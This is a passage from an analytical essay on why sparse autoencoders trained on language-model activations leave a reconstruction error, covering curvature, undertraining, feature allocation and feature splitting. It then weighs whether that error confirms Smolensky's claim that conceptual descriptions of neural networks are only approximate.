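A ring is easy to reconstruct because it lies in a plane. A curved set in a language model might bend into far more directions than an autoencoder can use at once. If so, curvature could explain part of the error floor.

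### Does curvature explain the floor?

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the error falls faster with width at some layers than at others. It covers all 844 residual-stream autoencoders in Gemma Scope, which span the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

They measured several properties of the activations at each layer. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which one can move from an activation without leaving the set of activations, and they estimated it from the distances between neighboring activations. To measure curvature, they fitted a flat subspace to an activation's 30 nearest neighbors and another of the same dimension to its 200 nearest, then recorded how much larger the share of variance outside the second was. On a flat set, the two shares would be about equal.

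Zaher and colleagues first fitted the scaling law without an error floor, because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, too few to estimate one. At $k = 50$, the exponent was lowest in the middle and final layers. Five-sixths of the way through each model, it was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues had measured at the same relative depth in GPT-4. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 88% and 81%.

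These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because geometry and error both change smoothly from layer to layer, and two smooth curves often correlate. The researchers therefore left out blocks of neighboring layers, along with the layer on either side, and predicted the exponents there from the remaining layers. Dimension and curvature together reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. The best formula using only a layer's depth reached −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative score is worse than guessing the average. However, after the researchers removed the part of the exponent that a flexible function of depth could explain, geometry did not predict the rest. The evidence therefore favors geometry over depth as a predictor but does not fully separate the two.

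Six layers, three in each model, had enough dictionary widths to fit an error floor. In both models, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Zaher and colleagues call this suggestive, which seems right. Three layers can be ranked in only six ways, so a single property would match the ranking of the floors in both models by chance once in 36 tries.

Including a floor in the fit also changes how fast the rest of the error appears to fall. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent was 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 without one. Under the fit with a floor, a dictionary about six times wider would halve the part of the error that width can remove, whereas under the fit without one, halving the total error would take a dictionary 20 to 320 times wider. A low exponent and a high floor are therefore partly two ways of describing the same flattening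 curve.

Too little training could cause some of that flattening. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million features on 16 billion. By the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the largest would have needed about 60 billion tokens to be as well trained as the smallest. At some settings the wider dictionary had a higher error than the narrower one, and the researchers left such points out of their fits. Undertrained wide dictionaries would produce a floor even if the activations had little or no geometric structure. The floor near 0.19 that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B also comes from Gemma Scope dictionaries, so undertraining could have contributed to it too.

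### A test on artificial surfaces

To separate dimension from curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in a space of 128 dimensions. Each point comes from a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers:

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{256}}\sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot z + \phi_j)$$

The term $Uz$ places the points on a flat $d$-dimensional piece, and the sum of waves bends that piece in random directions $v_j$. The researchers independently varied $d$ from 4 to 16 and the bending strength $a$ from about 0.3 to 5. They left 13 manifolds exactly flat. For each manifold, they trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features at five widths from 256 to 4,096, all with the same stopping rule.

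Dimension alone explained 82% of the differences between manifolds in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error left at the largest width, where it alone explained 51% of the differences and dimension alone 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with errors below 0.002%.

These percentages come from the 113 curved manifolds with at least 7 dimensions. A $d$-dimensional surface starts to bend in at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions beyond its own $d$. So 32 features can cover the maximum of 6 + 21 = 27 directions for $d = 6$, but not the maximum of 7 + 28 = 35 for $d = 7$.

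The experiment shows that curvature by itself can leave an error that a 16-fold increase in width doesn't remove. It is weaker evidence about language models, where an activation probably combines many manifolds and nobody knows their true shapes. Zaher and colleagues describe the "wall" as an error that extra width reduces only slowly over the range they could train. They don't treat the error at the largest width as that of an infinitely wide dictionary, and they leave open whether the wall would persist at greater widths.

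In an appendix, they go further and argue that the error from curvature would remain even if the dictionary vectors filled the manifold densely, because any combination of $k$ vectors still lies in a flat piece. That can't be right, because there would then be a vector as close as we like to every activation, and that vector alone would give a nearly perfect reconstruction. The error from curvature depends on the squared distance over which the flat piece has to match the curve, and this distance shrinks to zero as vectors are added. The error of $3.3/N^2$ on the circle shrinks in this way. The main text makes a more cautious claim that doesn't depend on the appendix.

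Noise remains another possible explanation for the floor. According to Zaher and colleagues, Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on pure random noise in 768 dimensions and got an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error requires a dictionary 34 million times wider. Noise has no curvature, but it varies in every dimension, which fits the finding that improvement is slower in higher dimensions. Curvature would add a second source of error, even in activations without noise.

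### Where do the extra features go?

Training may also use a wider dictionary's new features for something other than the missing concepts. In Michaud and colleagues' model of how a limited number of features is allocated, each new feature goes wherever it lowers the average loss most. That depends on how often the feature applies and how much it helps when it does.

Suppose 10% of activations involve a ring for the days of the week, and one more vector on the ring would lower the loss on those activations by 0.01. A rare concept appears in 0.05% of activations, and a vector for it would lower the loss on those by 1. Averaged over all activations, the vector on the ring lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the vector for the rare concept lowers it by 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005. Training therefore adds another vector to the ring, and the rare concept stays in the error.

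If every concept were a single direction, this wouldn't happen, because a second vector for the same direction would bring no gain. The dictionary would learn the most common concepts first. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the error from the concepts not yet learned falls as $n^{-a}$. The first term of the scaling law has this form, so the reducible error could come entirely from rare concepts.

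Now suppose that the concepts are manifolds, and that the loss on a manifold falls as $m^{-b}$ when it has $m$ features. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of concepts the dictionary learns still grows in proportion to its width. If $b$ is smaller, the number grows only as

$$n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times wider would learn only about 126 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common manifold was enough to cause the problem. A dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts, and almost all the remaining features went to that manifold.

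Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in practice, and much of their evidence suggests that it doesn't. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, $b$ was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. When they let the points vary in length between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Features in language models vary in strength, so the second case is probably more realistic. The researchers also looked in Gemma Scope for features with nearly identical vectors, which a finely covered manifold would produce. They found few, and in one dictionary they checked closely, each of these features had a nearest neighbor that was never active.

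Estimates of $a$ don't settle the matter. Michaud and colleagues found that the frequency of Gemma Scope features falls with their rank $i$ as $i^{-0.57}$ in one dictionary and $i^{-0.74}$ in another, and took this to suggest an $a$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1 + a$, which would make $a$ negative. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 for dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, which gives an $a$ between 0 and 0.2, though frequency fell much more steeply among the rarest features. Both groups measured features that a dictionary has learned, which may not occur as often as the network's own concepts.

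Bhalla and colleagues looked at what trained dictionaries actually do with manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three arrangements:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features covers the whole manifold, as three vectors do for the circle.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own small region, as 12 vectors do when only one can be active.
- In dilution, many overlapping features share the work, and no small group accounts for the whole.

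The study trained five kinds of autoencoder with 64 to 256 active features and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Then, for each manifold, it added features one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining one at each step. The reconstruction kept improving long after the features outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. So the dictionaries spread each manifold across many features, even though a handful would have been enough.

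For calendar years, most dictionaries learned some features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the research company Goodfire, where much of this team works, describes one temperature feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the opposite end of the manifold, for extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither they nor a low reconstruction error would reveal that the model arranges temperatures along a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues could partly recover the curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, though they call this a workaround. A dictionary whose entries were whole curves might need far fewer entries, but it would be one of the redesigned autoencoders, not just a larger one.

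### Narrower and narrower features

Even if a dictionary were wide enough to have almost no error, its features might be of little use. Imagine a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw the animal they specify. An autoencoder that can use only a few features at a time can't represent all 50 numbers separately, so it may learn one feature for giraffes and another for elephants. A wider dictionary can lower the error by adding features for "fat giraffe" and "young elephant". Researchers call this feature splitting, and a real example is the three base64 features that replaced one in a wider dictionary.

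The later layers of this network use the 50 numbers, not the category "giraffe". They would draw a unicorn if someone set the numbers correctly, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. A dictionary of animals would not describe this ability, however small its error. Even if each number had only two levels, there would be $2^{50}$ possible animals, about a quadrillion, and a dictionary that listed them all would be a much longer description than the 50 numbers.

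Unlike this network, a language model does an enormous number of different things, few of which are relevant to any one token, so its features are sparse. A dictionary that has to cover all of them may not have room for a separate feature for each of a thousand kinds of animal, which favors a small set of shared features. Widening the dictionary makes more room, and so weakens one of the pressures toward features that resemble the network's own variables.

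Within the range tested so far, wider dictionaries mostly seem to help. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. Wider dictionaries generally contained features that predicted the answers better, so adding narrow concepts doesn't immediately remove broad ones. Their features were also easier to predict from short patterns of tokens.

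People can mislabel narrow features, though. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scores well on a common test because it covers every case where the feature is active, but it also covers many where the feature is inactive. They expect more mistakes of this kind as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

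A list of 50 features also takes more information to specify in a larger dictionary. Naming 50 features out of 16 million takes about 980 bits, and naming 50 out of a dictionary 46 times wider takes about 1,260. Part of the apparent improvement from a wider dictionary therefore comes from using a longer description. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair because a wider dictionary passes more information through the same number of active features.

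The dictionary itself also gets longer. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries have about a million vectors of 3,584 numbers each for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. One of these dictionaries and its encoder together contain about 7.5 billion numbers, while the whole language model has about 9 billion weights. A dictionary 46 times wider, with its encoder, would contain about 345 billion. Taken to the extreme, the dictionary would become a lookup table with a separate vector for every activation. That table would have no error, but it would not be tractable, and Smolensky's claim depends on tractability (8c).

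## Does the reconstruction error confirm Smolensky's claim?

Someone who wanted to use sparse autoencoders to support the approximation thesis could argue as follows:

1. A list of active features is the best description we have of a language model's state in terms of concepts.
2. The list always leaves a reconstruction error.
3. The error affects what the network does.
4. No dictionary that anyone could build would remove it.
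5. Therefore, descriptions of the network in terms of concepts are only approximate.

Nobody appears to have published this argument. Philosophers do write about interpretability research, but they have mostly asked other questions, such as whether language models understand anything. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge interpretability researchers to work with philosophers on the field's concepts and methods of explanation. The closest argument comes from McCoy and colleagues, but their evidence for approximation is noise in a tensor product structure, not an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

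### Do the premises hold?

The case that features are the best available description is strongest when the goal is to reconstruct activations. Delisle and Tan compared autoencoders with two versions of principal component analysis, an older method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most. With 64 numbers for each activation, the autoencoders had a lower reconstruction error than either version.

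Good reconstruction doesn't make a description conceptual, though. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own level of computational organization, and tie the conceptual kind to features. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious, noting that some features don't clearly match concepts in the philosopher's sense and that others may stand for whole propositions or for properties of the network itself.

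This premise could fail in two ways. If many features aren't concepts, the purely conceptual part of the description leaves out even more than the reconstruction error, which supports Smolensky's claim. If some other conceptual description fits better, as the tensor product formula may for arithmetic and logic, conceptual descriptions don't have to be as imprecise as the autoencoder's error suggests.

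Smolensky didn't expect one best description. He described his circuit network as applying rules in sequence, the network for rooms as having schemas, and other networks as passing activity between concepts. He thought one should expect this mixture from approximate descriptions that each capture a different aspect of a system. So the error of one kind of description doesn't measure how accurately concepts can describe a network in general.

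The list always leaves an error, but an error in describing states can be harmless. Suppose an ordinary computer's memory cells hold 0 volts for a 0 and 5 volts for a 1, and each voltage drifts by up to 1 volt. A list of bits misses the drift. If half the bits are 1 and every drift in that range is equally likely, the list has an FVU of about 5%. But the computer treats anything below 2.5 volts as a 0 and anything above as a 1, so the drift never changes a result, and the program still describes the processing exactly.

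The argument therefore depends on the error affecting what the network does. A reply in the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* says the work on toy models is the source of the idea that whatever features can't explain should act roughly like noise, with no function of its own. The substitution tests count against that idea, because substituting the reconstruction did more harm than substituting random points at the same distance, and restoring the error improved the predictions. The evidence is weaker for end-to-end dictionaries, which preserve more of the network's behavior despite a larger error. The tests also don't show what the error consists of. In the experiment on plural subjects, an important part of it may have been ordinary grammatical number.

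The premise that no dictionary could remove the error goes well beyond the evidence, which mostly concerns wider dictionaries of the same kind. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) instead trained autoencoders on a single domain of text, and at every sparsity these explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's dictionaries. An improvement of that size would lower an FVU of 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on whether the percentages are relative or absolute. The floor that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma Scope was about 0.19, so specializing might reduce the error as much as an enormous increase in width would. The comparison is rough, because Gemma Scope's FVU in that domain may not be 0.31.

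A defender of Smolensky could welcome this result, because a dictionary for one domain gives up completeness and gains precision. Smolensky claims that a formal conceptual description can't be both complete and precise.

Attempts to improve autoencoders for general text have had mixed results. Delisle and Tan's modified autoencoder, which they call a bypass, cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. That error was 12–33% of the variance without the modification, and much of it remains with it.

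Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises are about the best description we have today of a network's states. Smolensky's claim is about the network's processing, and it covers every tractable description in terms of concepts.

### How much should the error change our minds?

An argument that doesn't prove its conclusion can still provide evidence for it. On a standard account, evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$ if $E$ is more probable when $H$ is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far we should change our minds:

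$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose we start out 50% confident in the approximation thesis. Some reconstruction error is certain if the thesis is true, let's say, and 95% likely if it is false. After learning that there is an error, our confidence should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 51\%$$

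The numbers are only illustrative, but 95% isn't unreasonable. A short list of features can't exactly reproduce most continuous sets of vectors, whatever produced them. Sparse autoencoders also leave large errors on artificial data that have an exact sparse description, and on networks with random weights.

The size of the error does little to confirm the claim either, because Smolensky expected descriptions of intuition to be rough but never quantified how rough. An FVU of 0.3 therefore fits his prediction no better than 0.1 or 0.6 would.

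The mere existence of an error can't raise our confidence in the thesis much, because we expected an error either way, but a more specific finding could make a much larger difference. Suppose researchers found that most of the error consists of interactions between concepts, and that this result was 60% likely if the thesis is true and 20% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and our confidence would rise from 51% to about 76%. If they searched properly and found that interactions didn't make up most of the error, the ratio would be 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, and our confidence would fall to about 34%.

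### Other explanations of the error

Sparse autoencoders would probably have some reconstruction error even if Smolensky's claim were false, because the error could have other causes. The simplest is that the dictionary lacks many of the network's concepts, which could in principle be added.

A defender of Smolensky could reply that a list nobody can finish is not tractable, so (8c) would be true anyway. This reply needs a fair standard for how long a tractable description can be. Smolensky counted descriptions in terms of units as tractable, and for Gemma 2 9B such a description contains about 9 billion weights. Dictionaries of a million features for each of the model's 42 layers, including the encoders, would contain about 315 billion numbers in total. That is 35 times as long, but a computer could still store it and calculate with it. The reply would be much stronger if a complete list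 needed trillions of features.

The error might also arise because the autoencoder is a poor instrument. A defender of Smolensky's claim can reply that researchers have tried many designs and all of them leave an error. This is stronger evidence if the designs fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five designs had an even chance of succeeding on a network that has an exact description in concepts. All five would fail only about 3% of the time if their chances were independent, but half the time if one shared flaw decided the outcome for all of them. Most sparse autoencoders share the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few fixed vectors, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

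A third possibility is that the network's concepts are precise but curved, or occupy several dimensions. For example, a network might place the seven days of the week 51.4 degrees apart around a circle and compute the day three days later by rotating the vector 154.3 degrees. "Three days after Wednesday is Saturday" would then describe both the states and the process exactly. Yet a dictionary of four evenly spaced vectors, used one at a time, would leave an FVU of about 18%. Engels and colleagues also cite work by Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks, which found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains.

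The defender could answer that such shapes aren't conceptual. A point a third of the way from Wednesday to Thursday has a precise position on the circle, but it matches no concept that people use for days. This answer is reasonable for days but poor for temperature, since people easily understand the idea of 19.5 degrees. If most curved features resemble temperature, a dictionary of curves could be both conceptual and precise.

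These explanations are all compatible with Smolensky's claim. A dictionary could lack some concepts, reconstruct others badly and miss the shape of still others, and the network could also have no exact laws at the conceptual level. But only the error that these explanations leave unaccounted for can serve as evidence for his claim.

### Would an error of zero refute him?

Some dictionaries have no reconstruction error but nothing to do with concepts. A dictionary with two opposite vectors for every dimension is one example. Even if an autoencoder had no error at any layer, and its features were all recognizable concepts with only a few active at a time, Smolensky's claim could still be true, because it concerns how the network gets from one state to the next.

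It might seem that exact states must bring exact laws with them. If the features $z_l$ at one layer determine the activations $x_l$, and the network's weights determine what happens to those, then a formula connects the features at one layer with those at the next:

$$x_l = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_l + b, \qquad z_{l+1} = \text{Enc}_{l+1}\big(x_l + F_l(x_l)\big)$$

Here $F_l$ is what the layer adds, and $\text{Enc}_{l+1}$ is the encoder for the next layer. This formula is complete, formal and precise, but using it requires turning the features back into an activation and applying all the layer's weights. It therefore describes the computation in terms of units, with concepts only as its input and output. Refuting Smolensky would require a tractable rule that leads directly from concepts to concepts.

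Whether such a rule exists depends on how the features interact. Suppose 20 features, each either on or off, influence a later feature. If their effects add up, 20 numbers are enough to state the rule. If every combination has its own effect, the rule is a table with $2^{20}$ entries, or about a million. The reconstruction error could be zero in both cases.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines the field partly by its search for causal-mechanistic explanations, which have to account for a process from end to end. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sparse autoencoders give researchers a list of active features at every stage. Even if every list were exact, the sequence would not explain the process, just as photographs of every position in a chess game would not explain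 the rules.

McCoy and colleagues found the same gap in networks with an almost perfect symbolic description. They trained small networks of four types to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, then replaced the networks' internal vectors with the output of a tensor product formula. The average share of lists with an entirely correct output stayed above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and was 97.3% for the other. But they don't claim that the networks compute this formula. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than how feathers grow.

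Transcoders come closer to providing laws than autoencoders do, because they predict what a layer does from features of its input. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, warns against drawing the contrast too sharply, since the two methods usually find many of the same features. But their errors mean different things. If transcoders had no error at any layer, their weights would relate features directly to later features. This would be strong evidence against Smolensky's thesis if those features were also concepts and attention had an equally exact account, but existing replacement models are far from meeting these conditions.

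The thesis allows for an error of zero, so we should not have treated an error as certain if the thesis is true. If we lower that probability to 98%, observing an error raises our confidence in the thesis from 50% to only 50.8%. An error of zero would then have had a 2% chance if the thesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so observing it would have lowered our confidence from 50% to about 29%. That would have been substantial evidence against Smolensky's thesis, but it would not have refuted it.

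### Is the claim too weak to be worth confirming?

Smolensky claimed that no tractable description of the intuitive processor in concepts is complete, formal and precise at once. This claim needs evidence, even though almost any description of a complicated system is approximate, because the corresponding claim is false of a LISP program and of a transformer compiled from a symbolic program. Those who think neural networks merely implement symbolic programs believe it is false of the intuitive processor too. Smolensky would need no evidence if he had claimed only that some conceptual description of a network is approximate, since even a LISP program can be described badly.

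The complaint works better against the argument from the reconstruction error. Without further premises, the error shows only that one kind of description, a sparse list of features, is approximate, which hardly anyone would deny.

Smolensky thought a theory of networks should work out when symbolic descriptions are good approximations, in what ways, and for what reasons. We have this kind of account for the ideal gas law, which becomes less accurate as a gas gets denser and colder because the molecules take up space and attract one another. This is much more informative than knowing only that the law is approximate. Similarly, evidence about where the reconstruction error is large or small would test Smolensky's view better than the fact that the error exists.

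### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The table lists three possible findings and whether we should expect each of them under the different explanations.

| Finding | Approximation thesis | Missing features | Poor instrument | Curved concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller error on explicit rule following than on fluent language | yes | only if the concepts in rules are more common | no clear reason | only if the concepts in rules are less curved |
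| Error concentrated in interactions between concepts | yes | no | possibly | no |
| No floor in networks compiled from symbolic programs | yes | yes | no | yes |

The difference between rules and fluent language follows from Smolensky's account of knowledge. He thought that the knowledge behind intuition depends heavily on context, while stored rules hardly depend on it. His example is a child who says "went" correctly, later switches to "goed", and then returns to "went". On his account, the connections that first produced "went" worked only while the child knew a small number of mostly irregular verbs, and they had to change once the child had learned many regular ones. A stored rule that the past tense of "go" is "went" wouldn't have needed to change. An autoencoder uses the same vectors in every context, so it should reconstruct states more accurately when they come from stored rules.

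Nobody seems to have published an autoencoder's error separately for the two kinds of processing. The nearest evidence is from GPT-OSS, where tensor product formulas reduced accuracy most in arithmetic and less in the English grammar tasks. This seems to be the opposite of what Smolensky's claim implies, since arithmetic has explicit rules and grammar comes naturally to fluent speakers. But every prompt included a worked example of the task, so none tested ordinary fluent language. A model that has seen millions of sums may also do arithmetic by practiced intuition rather than by rule.

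A fairer test would give a model the same problems with two instructions, either to answer at once or to apply a stated rule step by step. Researchers could then compare the reconstruction error on the words of the problem, using the same number of active features in both conditions. Because the words are identical, rarer vocabulary in one condition couldn't explain a difference in error.

To test for interactions, researchers could collect texts that contain concept A, concept B, both or neither. From the average activation for each group, they could compute

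$$\Delta = x_{AB} - x_A - x_B + x_0$$

If each concept just adds its own vector, $\Delta$ is zero. If the two concepts together add something new, like the contact between coffee and cup, $\Delta$ is that addition. Every activation is a reconstruction plus an error, so $\Delta$ also divides into a part the dictionary captures and a part it misses. A dictionary that missed, say, 20% of the vectors for the separate concepts but 80% of $\Delta$ would support Smolensky's view. But a poor encoder could produce a similar result, because an encoder is more likely to choose the wrong features when two overlapping ones are present.

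The existing evidence on interactions counts slightly against Smolensky's claim. In Claflin's experiment, products of pairs of features accounted for only about 1% of the original error. The result deserves little weight, because his model was small and briefly trained, and features may interact in ways other than products. If the result was four-fifths as likely under the thesis as otherwise, our confidence in the thesis would fall from 51% to about 46%.

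Even a clear interaction might reflect a poor choice of concepts. Suppose a network represents a list by combining each letter with its position from the left. The vectors for different lists must then satisfy an equation that McCoy and colleagues give as an example:

$$\text{QMZ} - \text{QS} + \text{VS} = \text{VMZ}$$

Replacing Q with V has the same effect whatever letters follow. Researchers trained ten networks to reverse lists, and a formula that described each letter by its distance from both ends of the list gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten. A formula based on positions from the left fitted poorly, which on its own could suggest that the letters interact with the length of the list. So an interaction in one vocabulary can disappear in another, and researchers should try other vocabularies before attributing interactions to the network itself.

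A transformer compiled from a symbolic program would help separate the autoencoder's errors from the network's, because any error floor in that network must come from the autoencoder. Researchers could then train a transformer of the same size on the same task and repeat the measurement. If the autoencoder left 10% of the variance unexplained in the compiled network and 25% in the trained one, the difference of 15 percentage points would have to be explained by what training had produced. The comparison would be imperfect, because a trained network may have more features active at once, which would make its activations harder to reconstruct.

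The list networks of McCoy and colleagues suggest how such a comparison might turn out for simple tasks. They learned from examples, yet a symbolic description fits them almost exactly. However, this result concerns the networks' output, not the distance between the real vectors and the symbolic ones. That distance could be sizable without affecting the output, just as small drifts in voltage don't affect a computer's results.
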